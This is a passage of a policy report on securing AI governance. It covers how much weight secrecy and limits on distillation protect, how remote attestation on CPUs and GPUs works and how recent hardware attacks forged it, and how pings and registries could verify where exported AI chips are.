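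| What happens | Delay for the would-be thief | Delay for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, and rivals keep their weights secret | 12 months | 12 months |
| Theft in month 2, and the thief keeps the copy private | 2 months | 12 months |
| Theft in month 2, and the thief publishes it | 2 months | 2 months |
| No theft, but a rival publishes equivalent weights in month 4 | 4 months | 4 months |
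| Private theft in month 2, and a rival publishes in month 4 | 2 months | 4 months |

If no one publishes an equivalent model, the theft gives the thief the capability 10 months sooner. If a rival publishes one in month 4, the theft gives it to the thief only 2 months sooner. In that case, even perfect security can't delay the thief past month 4, when the developer has finished a third of its safety work.

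A competitor that steals the weights also reduces the developer's lead. In month 2 it has a model that the developer finished in month 0, so it is two months behind instead of four. It may fall further behind again if it lacks the know-how to build the next model.

Keeping weights secret therefore restricts access to a capability only while the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that independent evaluators placed it near Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. But Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos 5, and models with similar benchmark scores may differ in skills such as breaking into a defended network. Haigh of the NCSC expects downloadable models to match the newest OpenAI models' cyber skills during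 2027, which would put the lag in those skills at anywhere from a few months to more than a year.

Policy can also change the lag. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and if more of them follow Alibaba in withholding weights, the lag may grow. Secrecy at the leading companies would then give more time before open models catch up, and a theft would do more damage.

### Distillation

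A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation. The developer of the new model (the student) sends the existing one (the teacher) a large number of prompts and records the answers. It then trains the student to make those answers more probable. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind as the teacher would. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

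Answers that include the teacher's intermediate reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Companies often hide the reasoning to prevent this, but hiding it also depends on security. In October 2026 the security company Xint reported a flaw in how OpenAI condensed long sessions. According to Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, the flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

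Limits on outgoing data help protect weights but are of little use here. A billion tokens of answers take up only about 4 GB, or 0.4% of a terabyte of weights, and they leave through the channel the company built for its customers.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling US models, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also say that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million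 is misleading because it omits the true cost of this data, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The companies allegedly spread their requests over pools of premium accounts and reached the American models through grey-market resellers, called "transfer stations", that conceal a customer's country. If so, enforcing a rule that treats online access as an export requires the provider to know who its customers are as well as keep the weights secret.

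Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang rejected the accusations as a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

Some details of the advisory are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or the list may contain mistakes. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published.

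The central claim is more plausible than the details. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier, although both have a commercial interest in the matter. The practice also occurs outside China. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. It is harder to tell how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation, because a model trained this way also needs a capable base, a lot of computation and good engineers.

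Providers can make distillation harder. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as accounts that run day and night, or new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately. The agencies advise companies to check identities, limit the depth of reasoning that suspected distillers receive, and quietly send them to weaker models. Under the last measure, a legitimate customer whom the company wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing why.

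Withholding a model altogether protects it better against distillation, since nobody can distil a model they cannot query. Mythos Preview, which only a short list of partners can use, is much harder to distil than a public product like Fable 5. Distillation therefore most undermines the compromise companies usually prefer, which is to sell access to a model and keep its weights secret.

### Whether secrecy is too brittle for policy

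Critics of these rules can argue that secrecy is a poor foundation because a single successful theft ends it completely, often without warning. A government may then go on relying on a restriction that no longer restricts its main adversary. Even without a theft, other developers catch up. The law firm Paul, Weiss said of the June order that action after a release will not always succeed, particularly with open models, and that models with abilities like those of Mythos already exist or soon will.

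The usual reply is that a few months of secrecy can be valuable even if it later fails. Many companies need a month or two to fix critical flaws, so a four-month head start gives them time for at least two rounds of repairs. They could use that time well by making repairs like Mozilla's to Firefox.

Imperfect security also works better over short periods. If the chance of theft were 5% each month, a developer that needs 4 months of secrecy would get about 3.5 on average before any theft, or 88% of what it needs, while one that needs 12 months would get about 8.7, or 73%. So if an equivalent open model will arrive in month 4 anyway, fairly good security preserves most of the possible delay.

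The critics are right about rules that need weights to stay secret indefinitely, such as a permanent ban on releasing a model that could help make biological weapons. The reply holds for temporary restrictions that last until a specific task is finished, such as a round of software repairs. Many actual rules have no such task or end date. The Diffusion Rule had neither for weights, and the June order ended only when the government changed its mind.

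A temporary restriction should also change if someone steals the model. Suppose a developer plans to hold a model back for a year and learns in month 2 that a foreign state has a copy. Waiting ten more months would still keep the model from criminals, but it would also keep it from hospitals and power companies that the state might attack. Giving many more defenders supervised access would probably be better than continuing as planned or publishing the weights, but the developer will know to do this only if it discovers the theft.

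## How a chip proves what it is running

Rules about how companies train and test AI depend on evidence from the companies' own computers. A developer may claim that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, or that it ran an agreed safety test on the same model it now sells. An inspector could check these claims by reading the code, data and weights, but few developers would hand those over, and thieves could also steal the inspector's copy. With remote attestation, the computer sends a signed statement of its identity and the software it runs, and the inspector can check that statement from a distance.

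Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts a protected program's memory with keys that the operating system cannot read, and restricts other software's access to that memory. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share a physical server with others. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that such environments separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data.

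### From the factory to the verifier

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a server in a developer's data centre is running an approved training program. At the factory, the maker of the server's chip puts a unique secret into it. The chip derives a signing key from the secret, and the maker issues a certificate for the matching public key. The regulator has to trust that nobody kept a copy of the secret and that nobody can read it out of the chip.

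When the server starts, a small program fixed in the silicon checks the maker's signature on the first piece of firmware and refuses to load it if the signature is wrong. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on. This procedure, called secure boot, keeps out software the maker has not signed, as long as the fixed program has no flaws. Nobody can correct a flaw in that program after manufacture. Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip must also reject versions the maker has withdrawn.

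Secure boot does not tell the regulator which software the server loaded. For that, the chip measures the software, which means computing a fingerprint as it loads each component. If H is the function that produces fingerprints, cᵢ is the i-th component and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, a typical scheme starts with m₀ = 0 and computes

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)).

The last value depends on every component and their order, so a match with the approved value shows that the server loaded the right program. The regulator still has to trust that the program has no flaws and that nobody has changed it in memory since it loaded.

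The regulator then sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The chip signs this number together with the measurement and the firmware version, so the developer can't replay an answer from last month, when the server was still running the approved program.

But the regulator also assumes that the answer comes from the server it has in mind. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an internet connection. None stopped an attacker from passing along a genuine server's answers while the user's data went to a different machine.

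To check the signature, the regulator follows the certificates up to the maker's root key, and has to trust that nobody has stolen the maker's keys. The regulator then compares the measurement with its list of approved programs, and rejects outdated firmware and any chip that the maker has revoked. The maker can revoke a compromised chip only if it learns of the compromise.

An AI server needs two attestations, because its AI chips (GPUs) work alongside an ordinary processor (CPU). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the verifier checks an Intel TDX report about the CPU's virtual machine together with a report from the NVIDIA GPU. The GPU releases its encryption keys only once the whole chain has been verified. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA's protection can't work without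 a CPU technology such as TDX or AMD's SEV. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore undermine a claim about an NVIDIA chip.

### What an inspector could learn

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests several uses for attestation in governance. A chip could sign a count of its computation, which a regulator could compare with a compute threshold. Developers could also prove that they used or avoided a particular dataset, or that they ran a particular safety evaluation, without showing anyone the model. Some proposals use the same signed replies to estimate where a chip is.

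The measurement taken at start-up identifies the training program, but the same program can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on the data and settings. The approved program would therefore usually have to keep a record as it runs. It could fingerprint the data and the finished weights, count the operations, and include all three results in the signed report.

A second approved program could then load the weights, confirm that their fingerprint matches, run the safety test and sign the score. An inspector with both reports would know that the tested model came from the declared training run, without seeing the weights or the data. The developer could not swap in a safer model for the test, because its fingerprint would differ.

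The inspector would still not know whether the developer had continued training the model on other chips that report nothing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. They think functions built into AI chips could eventually leave less room for error in checking declared uses than any other method they consider, but only after substantial further research.

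### When the owner is the suspect

A bank that rents a protected virtual machine mainly worries about hackers, other customers and dishonest staff at the cloud company. The cloud company guards the building, and it would lose business if its technicians tampered with the servers. In governance, the company or state under inspection owns the building, employs the technicians and can practise tampering with spare servers. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the hardware may have to withstand physical attacks by states.

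Commercial designs aim for much less. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting the properties of large AI models with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 chips, explicitly excludes attacks on the wiring between processor and memory, and the physical swapping of GPUs. It may suit a cloud customer, but a regulator would have to worry about both kinds of attack.

The wiring between a server's processor and memory is a weak point because the memory sits on separate modules that anyone with access to the machine can unplug. Encryption hides the data on its way to these modules, but in current server processors it is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, and an observer can recognise repetitions. The encryption also lacks freshness, which means the processor can't detect when it is reading an old version of its data.

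Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger protection, but for at most 512 MB of memory. Intel weakened the protection to cover up to 1 TB on servers. One way to provide freshness is to keep a counter for each block of memory, then counters for groups of counters, and so on, until a single counter at the top fits inside the chip. With blocks of 64 bytes and groups of eight, 1 TB needs 12 levels of counters. Each write to memory may require the processor to update several counters, which slows the machine.

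### The physical attacks

Between September 2025 and September 2026, academic researchers published four attacks that exploit this weak point by placing a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The attacks needed only cheap equipment, according to KU Leuven, Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

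| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | Protections that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Brief or limited access to the motherboard | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap (2025) | At most about $1,000 | Physical access | Intel SGX, with older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory, and NVIDIA's attestation through them |
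| DDRop (2026) | About $159 in parts | One short visit and control of the server's software | Intel SGX and TDX and, to a lesser extent, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory |

An outside thief would have trouble getting both kinds of access, but an owner has both from the start. Earlier work put the price of the equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts to show that hobbyists could afford it. An owner can therefore break the protections on these servers cheaply. Even the middle assumption about attackers, that physically guarded systems stay secure, doesn't help when the suspect is the owner, because the owner employs the guards.

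TEE.fail is the most important of the 2025 attacks for governance because it broke attestation itself. The researchers extracted a key from a fully updated Intel server that Intel's system rated as trustworthy. With that key they could sign false reports about any machine, and the reports would pass every check a verifier normally makes.

Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. NVIDIA's signature was valid, but the GPU described in the report was not doing the work. A developer could use the same weakness to send a regulator perfect records of an approved training program while its cluster trained something else. The researchers demonstrated the attack on two small applications, a tool for hosting code notebooks and a chatbot interface. A large training run would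 involve many more reports that have to agree with each other, so faking them consistently might take more work.

The TEE.fail attack could only read what passed along the wires, and its equipment had to slow the memory down, which a careful verifier might notice. DDRop uses a newer device that runs at full speed. On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues changed the recorded measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, so that Intel's firmware signed a false report. This matters to regulators because an owner could lie about its own machine in the same way. TDX has an optional mode with stronger checks on memory, but the researchers found that it does not prevent the forgery.

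### Software attacks and their fixes

Other 2026 attacks on AMD's protection didn't need physical access. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that StackWarp let someone who controlled a server run their own code inside a protected virtual machine.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) went further and forged attestation reports using only software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack succeeded every time. It caused the processor's security component to report a successful start even though its main table of memory permissions had never been set up. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described a different software method for forging these reports.

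AMD issued fixes for all three. It released the main StackWarp updates in July and October 2025, before the attack became public, and published firmware for Fabricked in April 2026. For Mior, The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD dated its own firmware 12 August and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. An owner who wants to cheat has an incentive not to install these updates.

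Attestation can help after a firmware flaw is fixed. AMD derives a chip's signing key partly from its firmware version, so a verifier can refuse reports from machines without the fix. But this doesn't help with reports that the regulator accepted before anyone knew about the flaw. A careful regulator would need to keep old reports and treat those from vulnerable machines as unproven, even if this puts a year-old training run in doubt.

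### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD have been far less willing to fix the physical attacks. Intel maintains in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. AMD announced no plans for mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), for the same reason, and had given the KU Leuven group the same answer. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. NVIDIA acknowledged TEE.fail and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

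AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025 it released updates for another physical attack on SEV-SNP that it also considered outside its threat model, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. That attack targeted firmware, which AMD could update, but memory encryption is part of the silicon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change memory encryption in current CPUs through an update.

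Schneier objects that physical access is the very threat these protections are supposed to stop. He has a point about the advertising, since vendors sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, and the provider can open the server. The chip makers can reply that they said years ago that the protections don't cover physical attacks, and that a locked building makes up for this. That is probably good enough for most cloud customers. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, although a successful forgery would be hard to notice.

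The reply that servers are kept in locked buildings holds for only some kinds of governance. After TEE.fail, some blockchain services began to check that servers were in a reputable cloud, or to accept only particular CPUs known to be in secure places. This could work for a regulator checking a small developer that rents from a large cloud company, as long as the developer and the cloud company do not collude. It would not work for a state inspecting another state's data centre, because the inspected state controls the building.

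### Sealed servers

One remedy is to make the wiring harder to reach without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident enclosure is visibly marked if someone opens it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. A tamper-responding enclosure, often called tamper-proof, also reacts to the intrusion, for example by erasing the keys when someone cuts its mesh of fine wires. Payment systems have long used small devices of this kind to protect their keys.

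An AI server is harder to seal than a small key-holding device. It needs a lot of power and cooling, so pipes and cables have to pass through the enclosure. Chips in large clusters also fail often, and technicians have to break the seal each time they replace one. An enclosure that erased its keys after an accidental knock could interrupt an honest developer's training run for days. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that someone still has to find or, if nothing suitable exists, design and manufacture.

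Seals that only show evidence of tampering must be inspected. Suppose an owner has opened 100 of 10,000 servers. An inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one broken seal (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the owner has opened only one server, the chance is 3%. Random inspection is therefore likely to catch cheating that requires opening many servers, but likely to miss it if one stolen key is enough to forge attestations for the whole cluster, as it could be in TEE.fail.

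A better system would tie each key to one server in a register and limit how much work that server could claim. The owner would then have to open many servers to fake a large training run. But this would not make it any harder for the owner to hide a small run.

### Designs that both sides can check

Seals would not help against a flaw or backdoor that was there from the beginning. Baker and colleagues propose dedicated hardware for secure boot and confidential computing, with an open design that outside experts have examined thoroughly. Today a verifier largely has to trust the work of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. China would be unlikely to accept an American company's assurance that American chips were reporting accurately, and the United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips.

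Publishing a design also helps attackers look for mistakes. Under a treaty this adds little risk, since a state that owns thousands of the chips can take them apart anyway. Publication also lets the inspectors and independent researchers look for mistakes. But experts can only test a design against the attacks they think of. Researchers had studied trusted execution environments for years before TEE.fail showed how cheaply an attacker could break the server versions.

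The factory also has to build the design that the experts approved. Inspectors could pick chips at random, remove their layers one at a time, photograph the circuits and compare them with the published design. This destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample. If a factory altered one chip in a hundred, a sample of 300 would again have about a 95% chance of including an altered one. The inspectors would still have to spot a change of perhaps a few hundred transistors among billions. Baker and colleagues treat automatic comparison of a scanned chip with its design as an open research problem.

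These checks complement each other. An open design helps little if the factory can depart from it, and a chip that matches its design exactly is still weak if the design has weak memory encryption. Even together, they need a seal or other protection against an owner who tampers with the chip after delivery.

### Replacing the chips already in use

None of these remedies fixes most of the hardware already in data centres. TEE.fail and DDRop exploit the CPU's memory, so defending against them might require replacing only the CPUs, which cost far less than the GPUs. In a common design with two CPUs and eight GPUs per server, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 CPUs. Someone would first have to develop a CPU with stronger memory protection, and it might not fit the existing motherboards. An inspector who doesn't trust NVIDIA's root of trust would need new GPUs as well.

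Leading chip makers would have to adopt the new designs, which usually takes years. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and secure chips become available in three years, after which nobody makes the old kind. By then, insecure chips would provide eight times as much computing power as the whole world has now. Two years later they would still provide that much, although they would make up only a quarter of the total.

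Owners of older chips would want to keep using them, so an agreement would have to say what happens to those chips. Governments could pay to have them destroyed or limit them to minor work, and Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors outside the chip might suit older hardware better. If an agreement ignored the old chips, a state could train a forbidden model on them while its new chips produced accurate reports on everything else.

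## Verifying where AI chips are

A chip can show roughly where it is even when nobody can be sure what it is running. Governments want to know where chips are mainly to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a chip sold lawfully to a buyer in Malaysia can later end up in Shenzhen without the seller finding out. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such figures are rough because they depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. According to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6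 million.

Satellite navigation, the obvious way to locate a chip, is easy to fool. Faking GPS signals can cost as little as $200, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, and the real signals may not reach inside a data centre. Internet addresses are unreliable too. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the US tightly restricts, at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that the owner might have routed traffic through China from somewhere else, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. A smuggler could use the same method to make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore.

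### Measuring distance by time

Ping-based location verification relies on the speed of light instead. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and measures the round-trip time, t. If signals travel no faster than v, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

d ≤ v·t/2.

The 2 is there because the signal covers the distance twice. Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds (ms). Light in a vacuum travels 300,000 km per second, or 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km.

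The owner can make the chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer, because the chip can't sign a random number before receiving it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 17 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore.

Each landmark's measurement puts the chip somewhere inside a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Delayed replies make the circles larger. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that the possible area might then cover the whole globe, which would itself be a reason to investigate.

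The regulator has to choose v, the assumed signal speed, carefully. Ordinary internet traffic is slower than light in a straight fibre, because cables take detours and data waits at busy junctions. If signals on a route usually advance at 100,000 km per second, a reply after 10 ms suggests that the chip is 500 km away. IAPS warns that an owner could make such an estimate too low by using dark fibre, a private, uncongested cable. If the cable is direct, the chip could be 1,000 km away and still reply in 10 ms. Radio signals are faster still, because they travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. Only the 1,500 km limit, which assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, holds for every connection an owner might build.

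Even a limit this loose can show which side of some borders a chip is on. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms, it can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. But Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light, a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply arrived in less than a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign. This matters because Vietnam was one of the routes to China that the research organisation C4ADS found in trade records, according to Diario TI.

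IAPS distinguishes showing that a chip is outside a restricted country from locating it anywhere in the world. It thinks chip makers should probably add support for the first as soon as possible, while the second still has unresolved problems.

### What the check depends on

The reply time sets a maximum distance to the key that signed the reply, but the regulator has to assume that the key is still inside the chip. Someone who extracts the key can put it in a small computer in Singapore, which will answer every ping promptly while the chip works in Shenzhen. TEE.fail describes extracting a signing key from an Intel server with cheap equipment, but Nvidia keeps its key on the GPU itself. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is very small and difficult to remove, though a motivated attacker with specialised tools might still try.

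Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need to extract 10,000 keys. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that this makes pings a cheap deterrent, particularly against large projects. The argument is good if each extraction takes a laboratory and several days, but much weaker if someone finds a software flaw that reveals the key of any chip of the same model.

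The landmarks must also report reply times accurately. Suppose an intruder takes over the Singapore landmark and makes it report 5 ms for a chip in Shenzhen. Other landmarks may not reveal the false report, because the owner can delay the chip's replies to them, and a slow reply is consistent with almost any location, including Singapore. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring quick replies to two or more landmarks near the approved site, run by different people on different systems.

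A reporting server collects the measurements. Anyone who can edit its records can mark thousands of missing chips as present without tampering with a chip or a landmark.

The results mean little without a chip registry, a database that lists each chip, its buyer and where it is supposed to be. If an intruder or a bribed employee records a batch of smuggled chips as scrapped, nobody will expect those chips to respond to location checks. Ordinary mistakes, such as missing a lawful resale, will cause false alarms.

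The landmarks, the reporting server and the registry are all online. If determined states can break into networked systems, a state that wanted smuggled chips could corrupt all three. A smuggling ring would find this harder. IAPS thinks combining location checks with a registry would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state attackers.

A smuggler can also avoid the check without breaking into anything, by keeping the chip offline or blocking the pings. Suppose 5 million chips are abroad and 1% of them fail to respond in a given week because of repairs or network faults. The regulator would then have 50,000 unresponsive chips to investigate, and 2,000 smuggled ones would be hard to pick out. They would stand out if they had all belonged to one buyer and stayed unresponsive for months. But they may have been training models in China during those months, since an unresponsive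 chip still works normally unless it also has a built-in way to disable it.

Chips also can't respond to pings while they are switched off for shipping. American authorities have hidden physical trackers in some server shipments to cover this stage, according to Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. The isolated data centres that best protect model weights can't respond to pings from outside either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, proposes on-site audits for these data centres.

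### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public evaluation of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It judges methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of its authors, the team considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Only pings and in-person inspections met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

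To compare physical inspections with pings, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up the leads it produces.

CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That looks optimistic for a large network. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which opposes the idea, cites CSET's range of 39 to 500 landmark servers. $1 million spread over 500 servers and three years is about $670 per server per year. That might cover the rent of an ordinary machine but would hardly cover protecting it from a foreign intelligence service.

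Pings and inspections also make up for each other's weaknesses. In March 2026 American prosecutors accused three men of a smuggling scheme in which, Diario TI reports, replica servers deceived inspectors. A replica has no genuine key, so it could not have answered a ping for the missing chip. Inspections, in turn, can catch a key extraction that pings miss, as when an inspector finds a small computer where the registry lists a rack of GPUs.

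CSET says location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise says that the added cost could deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. Some export-controlled chips lack the protected environment that would hold the key, according to R Street's account of the report. Signing in ordinary software is cheap but insecure, and new hardware would not help with chips already sold. CSET therefore prefers signing in firmware, which R Street describes as the least bad choice.

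A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it, and each may assume that another is keeping track of it. CSET wants a single body to know where each chip is meant to be and verify that it is there, however often it changes hands. This role could go to the chip designers, trusted third parties or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker would have a financial reason not to look too closely at a large customer.

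CSET would let companies choose and test their own methods at first. BIS could later require whichever worked best.

### The Chip Security Act

The main bill on location checks, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable.

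Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has given a different account of Nvidia's view, telling MIT Technology Review that company representatives had said in private technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Infobae. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But AI Frontiers had reported in May 2025 that Nvidia accepted that a system for sending limited data, including location, was technically feasible.

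In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a version of the bill to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden destination. The department could record every covered chip's location and current user, and make companies supply this information. The department could also require a report whenever a check fails, including when there is evidence of tampering.

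This version would allow both of CSET's preferred methods. It would also allow periodic assurances from American companies that keep continuous control of their chips, though the government would have to take these assurances partly on trust. The amendment does not direct the department to require hardware changes or any mechanism that disables a chip, so location checks would rely on the physical security of existing chips, at least at first. The department would later have to report on possible improvements and estimate what it would cost a smuggler to defeat them at scale.

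In early December 2026, several lawmakers still wanted to attach the Chip Security Act and related proposals to the defence bill, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. If Huizenga's version became law at the end of the year, the final rule would be due by the end of 2027.

### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its GPU monitoring software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool, which dates from 2025, already covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The software was originally optional, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

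CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* explains that the software collects data on power use, temperature, hardware and network delay. The GPU signs this data with credentials installed at the factory, and the software sends it to a verification server at Nvidia. Nvidia and BIS can then compare the result with the site on the export licence.

The announcement weakens the industry association's claim that tracking may be unworkable. Calling tracking "untested" is still partly fair, because running the software for cooperative customers is a poor test of whether a smuggler could defeat it. That depends heavily on where the software measures the delay. If a program on the customer's server measures it, a customer who controls that server may be able to change the number before the GPU signs it. A landmark avoids this problem if it times the reply itself.

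Nvidia also runs the verification server, which CSET advises against. Coverage is small. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware in October that approved countries had "tens of millions of GPUs in service". Even if the total were only 20 million, 100,000 GPUs would be half a percent of it, although many of the others may be chips that export controls do not cover.

Even perfect location checks would miss Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, because those chips are where they are supposed to be. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that China gets two-fifths of its AI computing power by renting it through the cloud. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 caps such rentals and requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Location checks could help enforce the licences, but not the cap.

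### Whether tracking creates a new weakness

Critics argue that a system for finding every advanced chip would also help attackers. R Street objects that location checks would add a network path into the most protected part of the chip, and that the landmarks would be connected to every chip they track. Attackers could disable the landmarks by flooding them with traffic, or manipulate network delays. Hoefer (2025) adds in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking could reveal sensitive sites. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as backdoors for the United States, which Nvidia denies.

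Supporters reply that a ping reveals very little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not reveal what the chip was computing. It adds that companies such as Nvidia already collect more intrusive data about how their customers' chips are running.

The reply is convincing about what a well-made system would reveal, but the critics also worry about mistakes in building one. R Street probably overstates the danger to the chip itself, because chips that support remote attestation already sign random numbers sent from outside. The chip doesn't have to accept connections from strangers either. IAPS notes that it can start the exchange, and the code that signs a reply can be small enough to examine closely.

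There is a stronger case against monitoring software that collects much more than location. Lava found the B300 chips through another Nvidia monitoring tool, which some owners had left open to the internet without a password. The tool also had a flaw, since repaired, that let outsiders crash it. An export regulator needs the time of a signed reply but has little use for data such as a GPU's temperature. Separating the location check from Fleet Intelligence's other functions would leave less for an intruder to steal or break.

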